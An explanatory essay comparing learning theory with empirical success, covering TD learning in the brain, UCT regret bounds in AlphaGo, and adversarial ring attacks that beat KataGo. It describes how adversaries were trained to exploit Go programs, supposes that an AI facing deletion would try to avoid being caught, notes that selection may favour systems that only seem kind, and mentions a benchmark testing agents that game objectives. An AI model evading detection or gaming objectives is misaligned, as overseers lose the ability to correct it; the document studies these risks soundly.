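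A learning algorithm can also lack a guarantee because theorists have modeled the learner's situation badly. A commenter in a 2015 forum discussion of MIRI's approach gave the example of finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. In the basic PAC setting, where the learner only receives random examples, these are not efficiently learnable under standard cryptographic assumptions, yet people seem to pick up such patterns without much trouble. In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify an automaton efficiently if it may ask whether particular strings are accepted and have its guesses checked. Children ask questions too, so the PAC result may not apply to how they learn.

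There may still be no compact theory of the whole brain. Ozkirli (2025) suggests in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* that complexity may make it impossible to reduce some behaviour to brain measurements. Even then, a theory of learning would be possible in principle, but it would be hard to check that a real brain satisfies its assumptions.

### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

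Theorists have made the most progress on reward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, is a method for predicting how much reward will follow from each situation, or state. Write V(s) for the current prediction in state s. When the learner moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and then corrects its prediction:

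V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The learner can update before the final outcome because it uses its own next prediction as evidence.

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a click, then gets juice worth 1, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. All predictions start at 0. On the first trial the juice produces an error of 1, and the prediction at the click rises to 0.5. On the second trial the move from light to click produces an error of 0.5, so the prediction at the light rises to 0.25. After many trials both predictions are close to 1. The juice now produces no error, but the light does, because the animal cannot predict when it will come on. If the juice does not arrive, the error is −1.

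Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave in much the same way. At first they fire when unexpected juice arrives. After training they fire at the cue, and they go quiet when expected juice does not come. Gershman (2017) credits Montague and colleagues with first describing this in TD terms, in 1996. More recent experiments switch the neurons on or off with light. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2020) reports several results from such experiments that support the idea that brief dopamine signals work as TD errors. DeepMind (2020) argued that a newer algorithm, which learns a range of possible rewards instead of only the average, may explain features of the brain's reward learning that the older theory did not.

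*Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an essay that draws on a rival model, disputes the match and argues that no part of the brain does TD learning. In this account, a separate circuit learns to predict the upcoming reward, and the brain subtracts that prediction from the reward that arrives.

If the TD account is right, its mathematics is a partial theory of a working brain, and what it guarantees depends on details. A brain can't store a separate number for every situation it might meet, so it has to generalise, for instance by calculating V(s) as a weighted sum of features of s. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD learning with such sums converges with probability 1. They assumed that the learner follows a fixed policy, updates states as it meets them, and makes its corrections smaller over time at a suitable rate. They also proved that, for the version given here,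 the remaining error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any choice of weights could achieve, or ten times when γ = 0.9.

Leemon Baird had shown in 1995 that the same kind of learner can fail completely if it updates states in other proportions. In his example, every reward is zero and the learner could represent the right answer exactly, but its predictions grow without limit. A smaller example shows why. It has two states and one weight, w, and the learner predicts w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. The learner starts at w = 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

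If the learner updates only the first state, the error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, and each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200. If the learner updates both states in turn, as it would if it learned from whole episodes, the second update multiplies w by 0.6. Each episode then multiplies w by 0.648, and after ten episodes w is about 0.013. The learning rule and the world are the same in both cases, and only the choice of which experiences to learn from differs.

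The brain does not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. Its behaviour changes as it learns, it replays memories out of order, and its networks do not calculate simple weighted sums. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example in which a nonlinear learner diverges even when it visits states in their natural order. The theorem therefore covers a simplified version of the brain's learning mechanism, and the evidence that the brain's own mechanism usually works comes from observation.

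Convergence would not make the predictions good for the animal either. In 2004 David Redish proposed a TD model of addiction in which a drug such as cocaine adds dopamine directly. Predictions can't cancel the error this adds, so the drug's learned value keeps rising even though the learning rule is working as designed.

### What a limited brain could do at best

TD learning concerns one mechanism, while bounded optimality is an attempt to describe what a whole brain might approximate with limited time, memory and energy. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the idea in 1995: a program is bounded optimal if no other program on the same machine would score better, on average, in the environments it faces. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have applied a similar standard, resource rationality, to human thinking. They look for the mental strategy that best balances the quality of a decision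 against the time and effort needed to reach it, then check whether people use it.

Suppose someone answers a stream of two-option questions, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. Each memory they consult points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Recalling a memory takes one second, and giving the answer takes another. If they consult one memory per question, they average 0.4 points every two seconds, or 0.2 per second. If they consult three and take a majority vote, they are right 78.4 per cent of the time, but each answer takes four seconds, so they average only 0.14 points per second. Consulting one memory is therefore the better strategy, even though it gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

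This helps explain how a brain can make so many mistakes and still be well designed. It doesn't guarantee that the mistakes are rare or small, because the best program for a slow machine may still be poor. The conclusion also depends on how much time or other resources the theorist assumes a decision takes. For example, if giving an answer takes nine seconds, using three memories earns 0.047 points per second, while using one earns 0.040. A theorist who can choose these amounts after seeing the behaviour can make many habits look optimal, so the amounts need to be measured independently.

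The brain may work without being optimal, since it isn't obvious that evolution could find the best program for one. Kosoy notes that when an agent can make irreversible mistakes, just approximating the best policy is NP-hard, even with only a few simple hypotheses. Computer scientists therefore expect the time required on the hardest cases to become impractical as the problem grows.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

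Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove a more ambitious hardness result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, namely that nobody can build a human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. The result concerns imitating human behaviour from data, so it does not bear directly on resource rationality, but if correct, it would undermine the idea that the brain shows what learning machines can do.

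The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect samples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, and a suitable program of limited size is known to exist. She only has to find, with a modest chance of success, a program that matches human behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the solver receives samples with a promise that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable.

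If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. She would run it on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and answer "perfect" if the best one beat chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so on this reasoning her fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems are "decoys", and that careful testing will show they are unlike people, however much they improve.

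The proof's weak point is the source of the samples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, observes that the proof needs a method that works on any source, while Dr Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would show that no network can learn to label ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although networks can do this.

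Guerzhoy also considers repairing the proof by assuming that people can carry out any algorithm, so that human behaviour includes every hard problem. But human working memory is small, and it isn't clear that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. Some human behaviour is certainly unpredictable. For example, nobody could learn to predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but failing at that task would not count against an AI, since other people fail at it too. A repaired proof would have to show that some behaviour that matters is unlearnable, even by methods with a built-in bias towards the right kind of pattern. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI impossible, not that it is achievable.

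Children are a difficult case for the original claim, because they learn to behave like people from a limited sample of what people do. Evolution presumably gave them a helpful bias, but that leaves the question of how evolution found it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, their existence would leave two explanations. Either P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

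This dilemma counts against a general claim that nature could not have produced such minds, but Dr Ingenia's theorem is weaker than that claim. Evolution did not have to copy an existing human. Any creature that did well was enough, and evolution's success tells us little about the problems it never solved. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* makes a similar point about proteins. Living things fold theirs quickly, although the general folding problem is NP-hard in standard models, because life has kept the sequences that happen to fold. The brain likewise shows that one way of producing intelligence was possible, but not that an engineer's preferred method will work or how safe the resulting systems will be.

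### Why people trust other people

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argued that enough brute-force search for things that succeed in open-ended environments will eventually produce intelligent agents, as evolution did. Nothing similar steers a search towards human values, which are complicated and depend on accidents of human history. Blind trial and error could therefore produce very capable AI long before anyone knew how to align it. The human brain supports her argument, because evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

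People reasonably trust pilots and reactor operators, but little of that trust rests on the brain alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration normally requires 1,500 hours of flying for a full airline licence. Treated as a test, 1,500 hours without a crash would show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, only that a pilot crashes less than once in about 217 hours. Airlines crash far less often than that. Passengers can trust a new captain because thousands of other people have flown after similar training, and because people are alike enough for one person's record to be evidence about another.

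Two copies of one AI model are more alike than any two pilots, so a million hours flown by copies can count towards the record of each. But copies also share faults, and a new version may need a new record. AI resembles people much less than people resemble each other. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim compares aligning values with a machine to explaining a word that has no equivalent in another language. She adds that machines lack even basics that people share, such as having families and wanting to survive. Training on human writing may narrow the gap. Kosoy thinks it helps, but told Petillo that nobody knows how such a system will generalise when it has to do things no human has done.

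Pilot licensing depends on candidates resembling other people. An examiner who sees a candidate recover from a stall and read the instruments can assume much about the candidate's eyesight, common sense and desire to land safely. An AI might pass every item and still lack something the examiner never thought to check. Licensing also fails when people hide relevant facts about themselves. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed his illness from his employer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

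That was terrible, but one pilot could destroy only one aircraft. Institutions use second operators, separate keys, elections and courts to limit what any person can do, because people who behave well with little power do not always do so with a lot. Engineers can limit an AI's powers in the same way. The limits weaken if the AI runs as thousands of copies or if its owners give it more control because it is useful, and an AI much more capable than its guards might get around the limits.

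Punishment carries over least to AI models. The threat of prison deters people who expect to live with the consequences and mind them. Developers can retrain or delete a model to fix a fault they have caught, but this deters the model only if it has goals that deletion would frustrate. Such a model would also have a reason to avoid being caught. The law can still punish the company, which gives its managers a reason to be careful.

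### Testing brain-like learners

The most direct case for treating AI as people treat brains comes from a commenter in the 2015 discussion of MIRI's approach. The commenter disputed MIRI's view that testing would not be enough, and asked why developers could not start early with perhaps 100 childlike AGIs and keep copying the safest designs as the population grew and became more intelligent. They expected successful AGI to resemble the brain, because the brain does so much with so little energy, and thought such systems too complex for formal analysis. They pointed out that engineers in computer graphics judge a new approximation by how well it works, without waiting for a theorem.

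MIRI's researcher replied that he was not asking for exact solutions. He argued that builders of early expert systems could also have said the world was too messy for theory, before Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced many improvised rules with a general method. The commenter answered that these models had taken over only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks eventually displaced hand-written rules in most others. Both accounts can be true, and we cannot infer from either whether a similar theory will be found for AGI.

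Another participant said the difficulty with the childlike AGIs is that a safety property shown in a small system must still hold when the system gets more computing power. The participant imagined a theorem about a design that becomes less certain of its values as its model of the world grows, and so acts more cautiously until it receives more training. Nobody in the discussion had such a theorem. The commenter instead proposed measuring how kindly the systems behave at each stage and studying how that changes with scale.

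Even if all 100 systems behaved well in the first stage, and each was an independent draw from the designs a project might produce, the share of badly behaved designs could still be as high as 6.7 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. Testing more childlike systems would lower that figure, but it would not settle how they behave as adults. Parents can look to the adult lives of earlier generations of children, but the first AGIs would have no adult predecessors. Repeated selection for good behaviour would also favour both designs that are kind and designs that are good at seeming kind.

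The commenter also asked whether anyone can guarantee the safety of future human populations. Nobody can, and people still have children. But each child grows up among adults who are at least as strong and far more experienced, and has decades to earn their trust before gaining much power over them. An AI project could copy that arrangement only by keeping its systems weak until its developers learn how they turn out.

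## AlphaGo and later Go programs

AlphaGo's designers published its learning algorithm, whereas theorists have to guess at the brain's. Mathematicians have also proved both encouraging and discouraging results about the kind of search AlphaGo uses, so we can compare what people could prove with how Go programs played.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 10^360 possible games, so no program can search them all.

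### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to shrink the search. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network picked the expert's move in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

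The value network learned from the results of games that this stronger copy played against itself. When DeepMind had earlier trained the network on human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind fixed this by taking just one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234 respectively.

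During a game, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves already in the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, and u is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and use the policy network to give each legal move a probability, P.
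3. Evaluate the new position with the value network, then play the game out quickly with a much simpler policy that needs two microseconds per move. Average the two results.
4. Use this figure to update Q for every move on the path, and add one to each move's visit count.

When its time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. In tests it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0.

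### Two selection rules

The first step of the simulation is the part that theorists have studied most. AlphaGo's rule descends from UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. UCT takes the move with the largest value of

(average result of the move) + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of times the search has visited the position and n is the number of times it has tried the move. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with little evidence behind them, since it shrinks as n grows. It also rises slowly whenever the search tries something else, so the search never gives up on a move for good. Its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality: if a move's results were independent draws from one fixed source, its true average would exceed this total with probability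 at most 1/t^4.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 90 times with an average result of 0.6, and move B 10 times with an average of 0.4. UCT scores A at 0.92 and B at 1.36, so the search tries B next.

AlphaGo's rule replaces the second term with one that depends on the policy network. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, write it out in full as

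Q + c × P × √t / (1 + n),

where c is a constant such as 2 or 4. Let c be 2, and suppose the policy network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.02. A now scores 0.75 and B scores 0.44, so the search returns to A. If both averages stay the same, B has to wait until the position has had about 3,750 visits. The policy network saves a great deal of work on poor moves in this way, but a good move that it considers unlikely gets hardly any attention.

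### What theorists proved about UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of UCT recommending the wrong move approaches zero as the number of trials grows. They also proved that the expected number of times it takes an inferior move grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, as does its regret, which is its loss compared with always taking the best move.

The proof is difficult because a move's results depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search learns, so the bonus is not a true upper bound on how good the move might be. The proof therefore works upwards. Results at the bottom of the tree are stable, so the choices one level up eventually settle, then the choices above those, and so on to the top. The theorem allows for the time this takes with a constant, N0, which represents an initial period in which anything may happen. Kocsis and Szepesvári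 show that N0 is finite but do not estimate its size.

AlphaGo's rule also returns to every move eventually, provided the policy network gives the move some probability, because √t keeps growing. With unlimited time, the search would cover the whole tree. But Go has 10^360 possible sequences of moves, so this does not guarantee the quality of a move chosen in a few seconds or minutes.

### A bad tree for UCT

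In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed how long the initial period can be. Their example is a tree of depth D with two choices at each step, in effect stopping or going on.

When D is 20, stopping immediately earns 0.95, and each time the search goes on before stopping lowers the reward by 0.05, down to 0 at the last step. But going on all 20 times earns 1, the best result in the tree. The search tries stopping first whenever it reaches a new position.

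It therefore collects 0.95, then goes on once and collects 0.90. Until it finds the final reward, everything it sees by going on is at least 0.05 worse than what it gets by stopping. The same is true at each later position, where the gap is again at least 1/D. The search goes on only if the bonus for a rarely tried move makes up this gap. Suppose it has reached one position m times and the next position k times. It can then go on only if √(2 ln m / k) is at least 1/D, which means that

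m ≥ e^(k/(2D²)).

The visits needed at one position are thus exponential in the visits needed at the next. Coquelin and Munos concluded that the number of trials needed to find the reward of 1 is at least a tower of D − 1 exponentials (e to the power of e to the power of e, and so on). They also considered a version that explores more, with √(√t / n) as the bonus. In that version m only has to be at least k²/D⁴, and repeated squaring gives a double exponential, which they put at 10^156,837 trials for D = 20.

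Orseau and Munos found a mistake in each calculation. The expression e^(k/(2D²)) is large only if k is much larger than 2D², which is 800 in this example. If k is 2, the expression is barely above 1, so the tower does not start to grow. In the second calculation, the powers of D in the denominator should double at each level, but the original proof adds them as 1 + 2 + 3.

Their repair uses the fact that, until the search finds the final reward, it has never continued past a position more often than it has stopped there. Each position therefore needs at least twice as many visits as the next one. This doubling, applied backward from the end of the tree, eventually raises the required number of visits to 4D³, and from there the number grows by repeated exponentials. The number of exponentials is D − 3 log₂ D − 3, rounded down.

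For D = 20 this leaves four exponentials instead of 19, but the result is hardly less extreme, since the second exponential already gives a number with more than 100 trillion digits. For D = 16 only one exponential remains, and the bound is e^32, or about 79 trillion trials, for a tree with 65,536 endpoints. The corrected double exponential for the more exploratory version gives no useful bound at D = 20, but reaches about 10^77 by D = 30.

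The same method works for AlphaGo's rule if the policy network gives both choices equal probability and Q is a plain average. The number of trials is then at least 2^(2^L), where L is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down, and c now includes the probability of one half. For D = 20 and c = 2, L is 8 and the bound is 2^256, or about 10^77 trials, while checking every endpoint would take about a million. The paper's worked example gives 2^2048, which doesn't follow from its formula.

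In this tree the search loses little per trial, because it mostly collects 0.95 out of a possible 1. But compressing all the rewards for stopping into the range below 0.5 would make the gaps smaller and the bounds somewhat weaker, while the number of trials would still grow extremely fast with D. The search would then lose more than half the available reward on nearly all of those trials.

### Why such trees did not stop AlphaGo

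One bad tree is enough to prove a worst-case result, and the proof gives no reason to think that Go positions often resemble that tree. In a position that did, the best line of play would look steadily worse for many moves and then turn out well at the very end. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees and found that the number of trials it needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the depth of the tree. That is about the same growth rate as for alpha-beta search, the standard method in computer chess, and far below the worst case.

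Chess is less favourable to UCT. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) gave UCT a good chess evaluation and 50,000 trials per move, but it played only about as well as a conventional search to depth two. In 52 per cent of the 50 grandmaster games they examined, shallow and deep searches gave sharply different values for the best move in at least one position. Chess has many such positions, where a wrong move looks fine until the opponent finds the right reply. When they built artificial trees with hidden winning strategies, UCT's search time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. Difficult trees therefore occur in real games, though in much milder forms than the one in the proof.

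AlphaGo's networks also break the assumptions behind the bound. If the policy network assigns a high probability to continuing, the search continues from the start. If the value network gives a good position a high value early, the search doesn't have to reach the end to identify it. A misleading network would make the search perform worse. No theorem establishes how often the networks are right about Go positions, and DeepMind found out by playing games. AlphaGo also had an easier task than the theorems address, because it only had to play better than its opponent, while regret measures the loss against perfect play.

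Coquelin and Munos designed a version of UCT with a reliable bound on its total loss at every stage. It explores much more near the top of the tree, and they acknowledge the drawback. Even if one branch contained only zeros and the other only ones, the search would divide its time almost equally between them for a period exponential in the depth. For a tree with two choices per position and a depth of 150, one term in the bound is about 2 × 10^71. Because the loss per trial is at most 1, the bound is uninformative until the search has run more than that many trials. A Go program built this way would have a stronger formal guarantee than AlphaGo but would play very badly.

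They got better bounds for another algorithm by assuming that endpoints below a good position have similar values. This assumption often fails in Go, where one stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Later theorists have analysed other modified searches. *POLY-HOOT*, for example, proves that a version for continuous choices converges at a polynomial rate. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice even for the planning problems where it has succeeded.

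The bad tree therefore rules out a useful speed guarantee for UCT that holds on every tree. To prove a useful guarantee for a Go program, someone would have to identify a property of Go positions and show that the program's networks exploit it. Nobody has done this, but AlphaGo still became the strongest Go player in the world. This is good evidence that a learning system can be excellent when its only known guarantees are useless, though it doesn't show whether AlphaGo was also reliable.

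### The lost game and the cyclic attack

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. It lost the fourth game after replying badly to Lee's 78th move, an unexpected wedge in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent on move 79, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

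Nobody could have predicted this from AlphaGo's earlier record. It had lost only one of its 495 games against other programs. If we treat those games as independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of losing to such opponents was less than about 1 per cent. That is a valid average-case guarantee, but it does not cover games against Lee Sedol.

A more serious weakness appeared in KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019 and which was the strongest Go program available for download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed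 positions into that network but not read its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. In Go the game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no credit for territory that still had a few enemy stones in it. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

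They repeated the attack against this protected version and got a different adversary, whose training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Amateurs can see that such a ring is in danger, but KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is far stronger than any human, the adversary still won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. When KataGo ran 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

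Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai in the same way.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions of this type. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that used even a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring.

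In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in more depth. They considered Go a favourable case because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and self-play already trains a program against an opponent trying to win. People also understand the ring attack well enough to teach a beginner to avoid it.

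They first tested later versions of KataGo, for which Wu had kept adding difficult positions. New adversaries still beat these versions with ring attacks. One adversary exploited an unrelated weakness. KataGo would give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing back. This adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move.

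For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. After each round, KataGo beat the latest adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at moderate search. The ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of games against the final version at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary, which had not played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 simulations, so the defence had made attacks harder.

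The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small local patches, and Wu had suggested that this might make them misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the same attack still worked. The program played at about the level of top professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes it as just short of superhuman.

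| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Wins for the best ring-attack adversary reported |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

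The rows show that none of the defences solved the problem, but they can't be used to rank the defences because the effort put into each attack differed. Any fixed adversary was easy to defend against, which suggests that training against enough different attacks might work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Their peer-reviewed version came out in 2025 with the same conclusion, and nobody seems to have published a defence since then that withstands newly trained adversaries.

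### Would a theorem have excluded these losses?

None of the theorems that apply to these programs would have revealed their weakness to adversarial opponents. UCT's guarantee takes effect only after a number of simulations that has no practical limit, and KataGo was still losing most games against an adversary at 10 million simulations. A statistical bound based on past games applies only to new opponents of the same kind, so it doesn't cover an adversary designed to play differently.

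One theorem would have ruled out KataGo's losses to adversaries if its assumptions had been true. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Go normally has no draws, because White receives extra points that include a half-point, so with perfect play one colour always wins. A program at equilibrium would win every game with that colour, so an adversary that swapped colours with it after each game could win at most half, not 97 per cent. But these proofs assume, for instance, that each player repeatedly finds the best possible reply to the average of the opponent's past play. KataGo's training only improves one network a little at a time, using a tiny sample of possible games. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the result did not carry over to real programs, though they note that one might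 have hoped it would.

Formal verification lacked a specification for the tank photographs, but one is easy to write for Go: never lose from a winning position. Checking this would require knowing which positions are winning, and nobody can compute that for the full board.

Narrower guarantees are possible. AlphaGo could not make an illegal move, because its search only considered legal ones. The rule about passing prevented a class of losses by restricting KataGo's moves, regardless of its network's output. The rule did not prevent losses involving rings of stones, which nobody had thought of at the time. A designer can exclude a failure this way only after describing it precisely, and KataGo's users had not noticed the problem with rings in about three years of play and analysis.

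### Knowing that a program aims to win

Some people draw a more hopeful lesson from AlphaGo. Nobody can predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. But we don't need to, because we know it is trying to win and can expect the move to help. They argue that we similarly wouldn't have to predict the actions of a very intelligent AI if we knew that its goals matched ours.

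Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument in an essay for an AI risk contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They accept that safety does not require predicting every action, but say it does require predicting that the actions will tend to have acceptable results. Whether knowing the system's goal lets us predict this depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, we have to predict the behaviour before we can know the goal. If the system acquires its goal in training, we may be wrong about what it acquired. For example, a robot trained to find the red square in a maze might have learned to like red floors, and start painting everything red once it gets some paint. If engineers could write the goal directly into the system, knowing it would be enough, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum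 see no sign that anyone will be able to do this for advanced AI.

AlphaGo is closer to the last case than most AI systems are. Its designers programmed in the rules for scoring a finished game, and its search chose moves by their estimated chance of winning. We can be confident about its aim without watching it play, so it is a poor model for systems whose goals come entirely from training.

Even in this favourable case, knowing that a program aims to win is a reason to expect a win only if the program evaluates positions correctly. KataGo was also aiming to win when it formed the rings that lost it the game, but its evaluation was wrong by almost the largest possible margin. An AI with exactly the right goals could similarly cause a disaster while estimating that all was well.

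Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suggest that no simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. If one existed, the system could run it on itself and learn the outcome of its deliberation in advance, which they consider impossible. But AlphaGo's designers knew that it would always choose a legal move, and AlphaGo could have known this too without paradox, because nothing in its deliberation could change it. The argument may therefore apply to safety that depends on what a system decides, but it doesn't rule out making a system safe by limiting what it can do.

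### How far the comparison with Go goes

The rules of Go are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. DeepMind generated 30 million self-play games for AlphaGo's value network alone, knowing that real games would follow the same rules. Developers of an AI that advises governments or runs laboratories have no such simulator, and their system may change the world it was trained on.

The score in Go is equally clear. Winning is all that anyone wanted from AlphaGo, and it could win only by playing Go, because it could only name a point on the board. A system with other ways to act may be able to win by other means. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether AI agents game their objectives, includes a task in which an agent has to beat KataGo from a favourable position. The agent has an hour, and besides making moves it can open files and send requests to other software. The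 instructions do not explicitly forbid help from a Go engine, but the task's designers expect the agent to rely on its own skill. They keep the engine and the list of known good moves outside the files that the agent can see, a precaution that AlphaGo's designers did not need to take.

Tseng and colleagues argue that if strongly superhuman programs cannot be made robust in a domain as simple as Go, it will probably be even harder in more open-ended ones. The argument has some force, since most of the differences between Go and those domains make robustness easier in Go. But Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attackers could also practise against a frozen copy as often as they liked, and many AI systems will never face anyone who can do that. As in the coin example from the forum debate, a rare error matters much more when somebody is looking for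 it. For a system with no adversary, inside or outside it, Lee Sedol's one win in five games against AlphaGo is probably a better guide to the danger than the attackers' 97 per cent win rate.

Losing at Go is also harmless, which affects how people find and repair faults. DeepMind could let AlphaGo lose to Lee in public, and Wu could add the new positions to KataGo's training and release another version. People who expect smaller failures to come before catastrophic ones can cite this as an example, although the rings still worked after about 18 months of repairs. Nobody found the rings until after about three years of public use, and if the first one had killed people instead of winning a game, the program would have appeared to have a very good safety record until then.

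## Neural networks that worked before there was a theory

Researchers have trained neural networks like those in AlphaGo and KataGo since the 1980s without a theory that explains why the training works. The history of these networks gives a rough test of how demanding guarantees affects a field, because in the late 1990s many machine learning researchers left neural networks for methods with better theorems. In December 2017, a conference speech started a public argument about how much theory the field needed and what it had lost through that earlier preference.

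### The alchemy dispute

The speaker, Ali Rahimi of Google, had won an award with Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, for a paper they had published ten years before. The award was given at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. As Synced (2017) reported, Rahimi told the audience that "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. He said this was fine for photo-sharing services, but he wanted something better for systems that affect health care and public debate.

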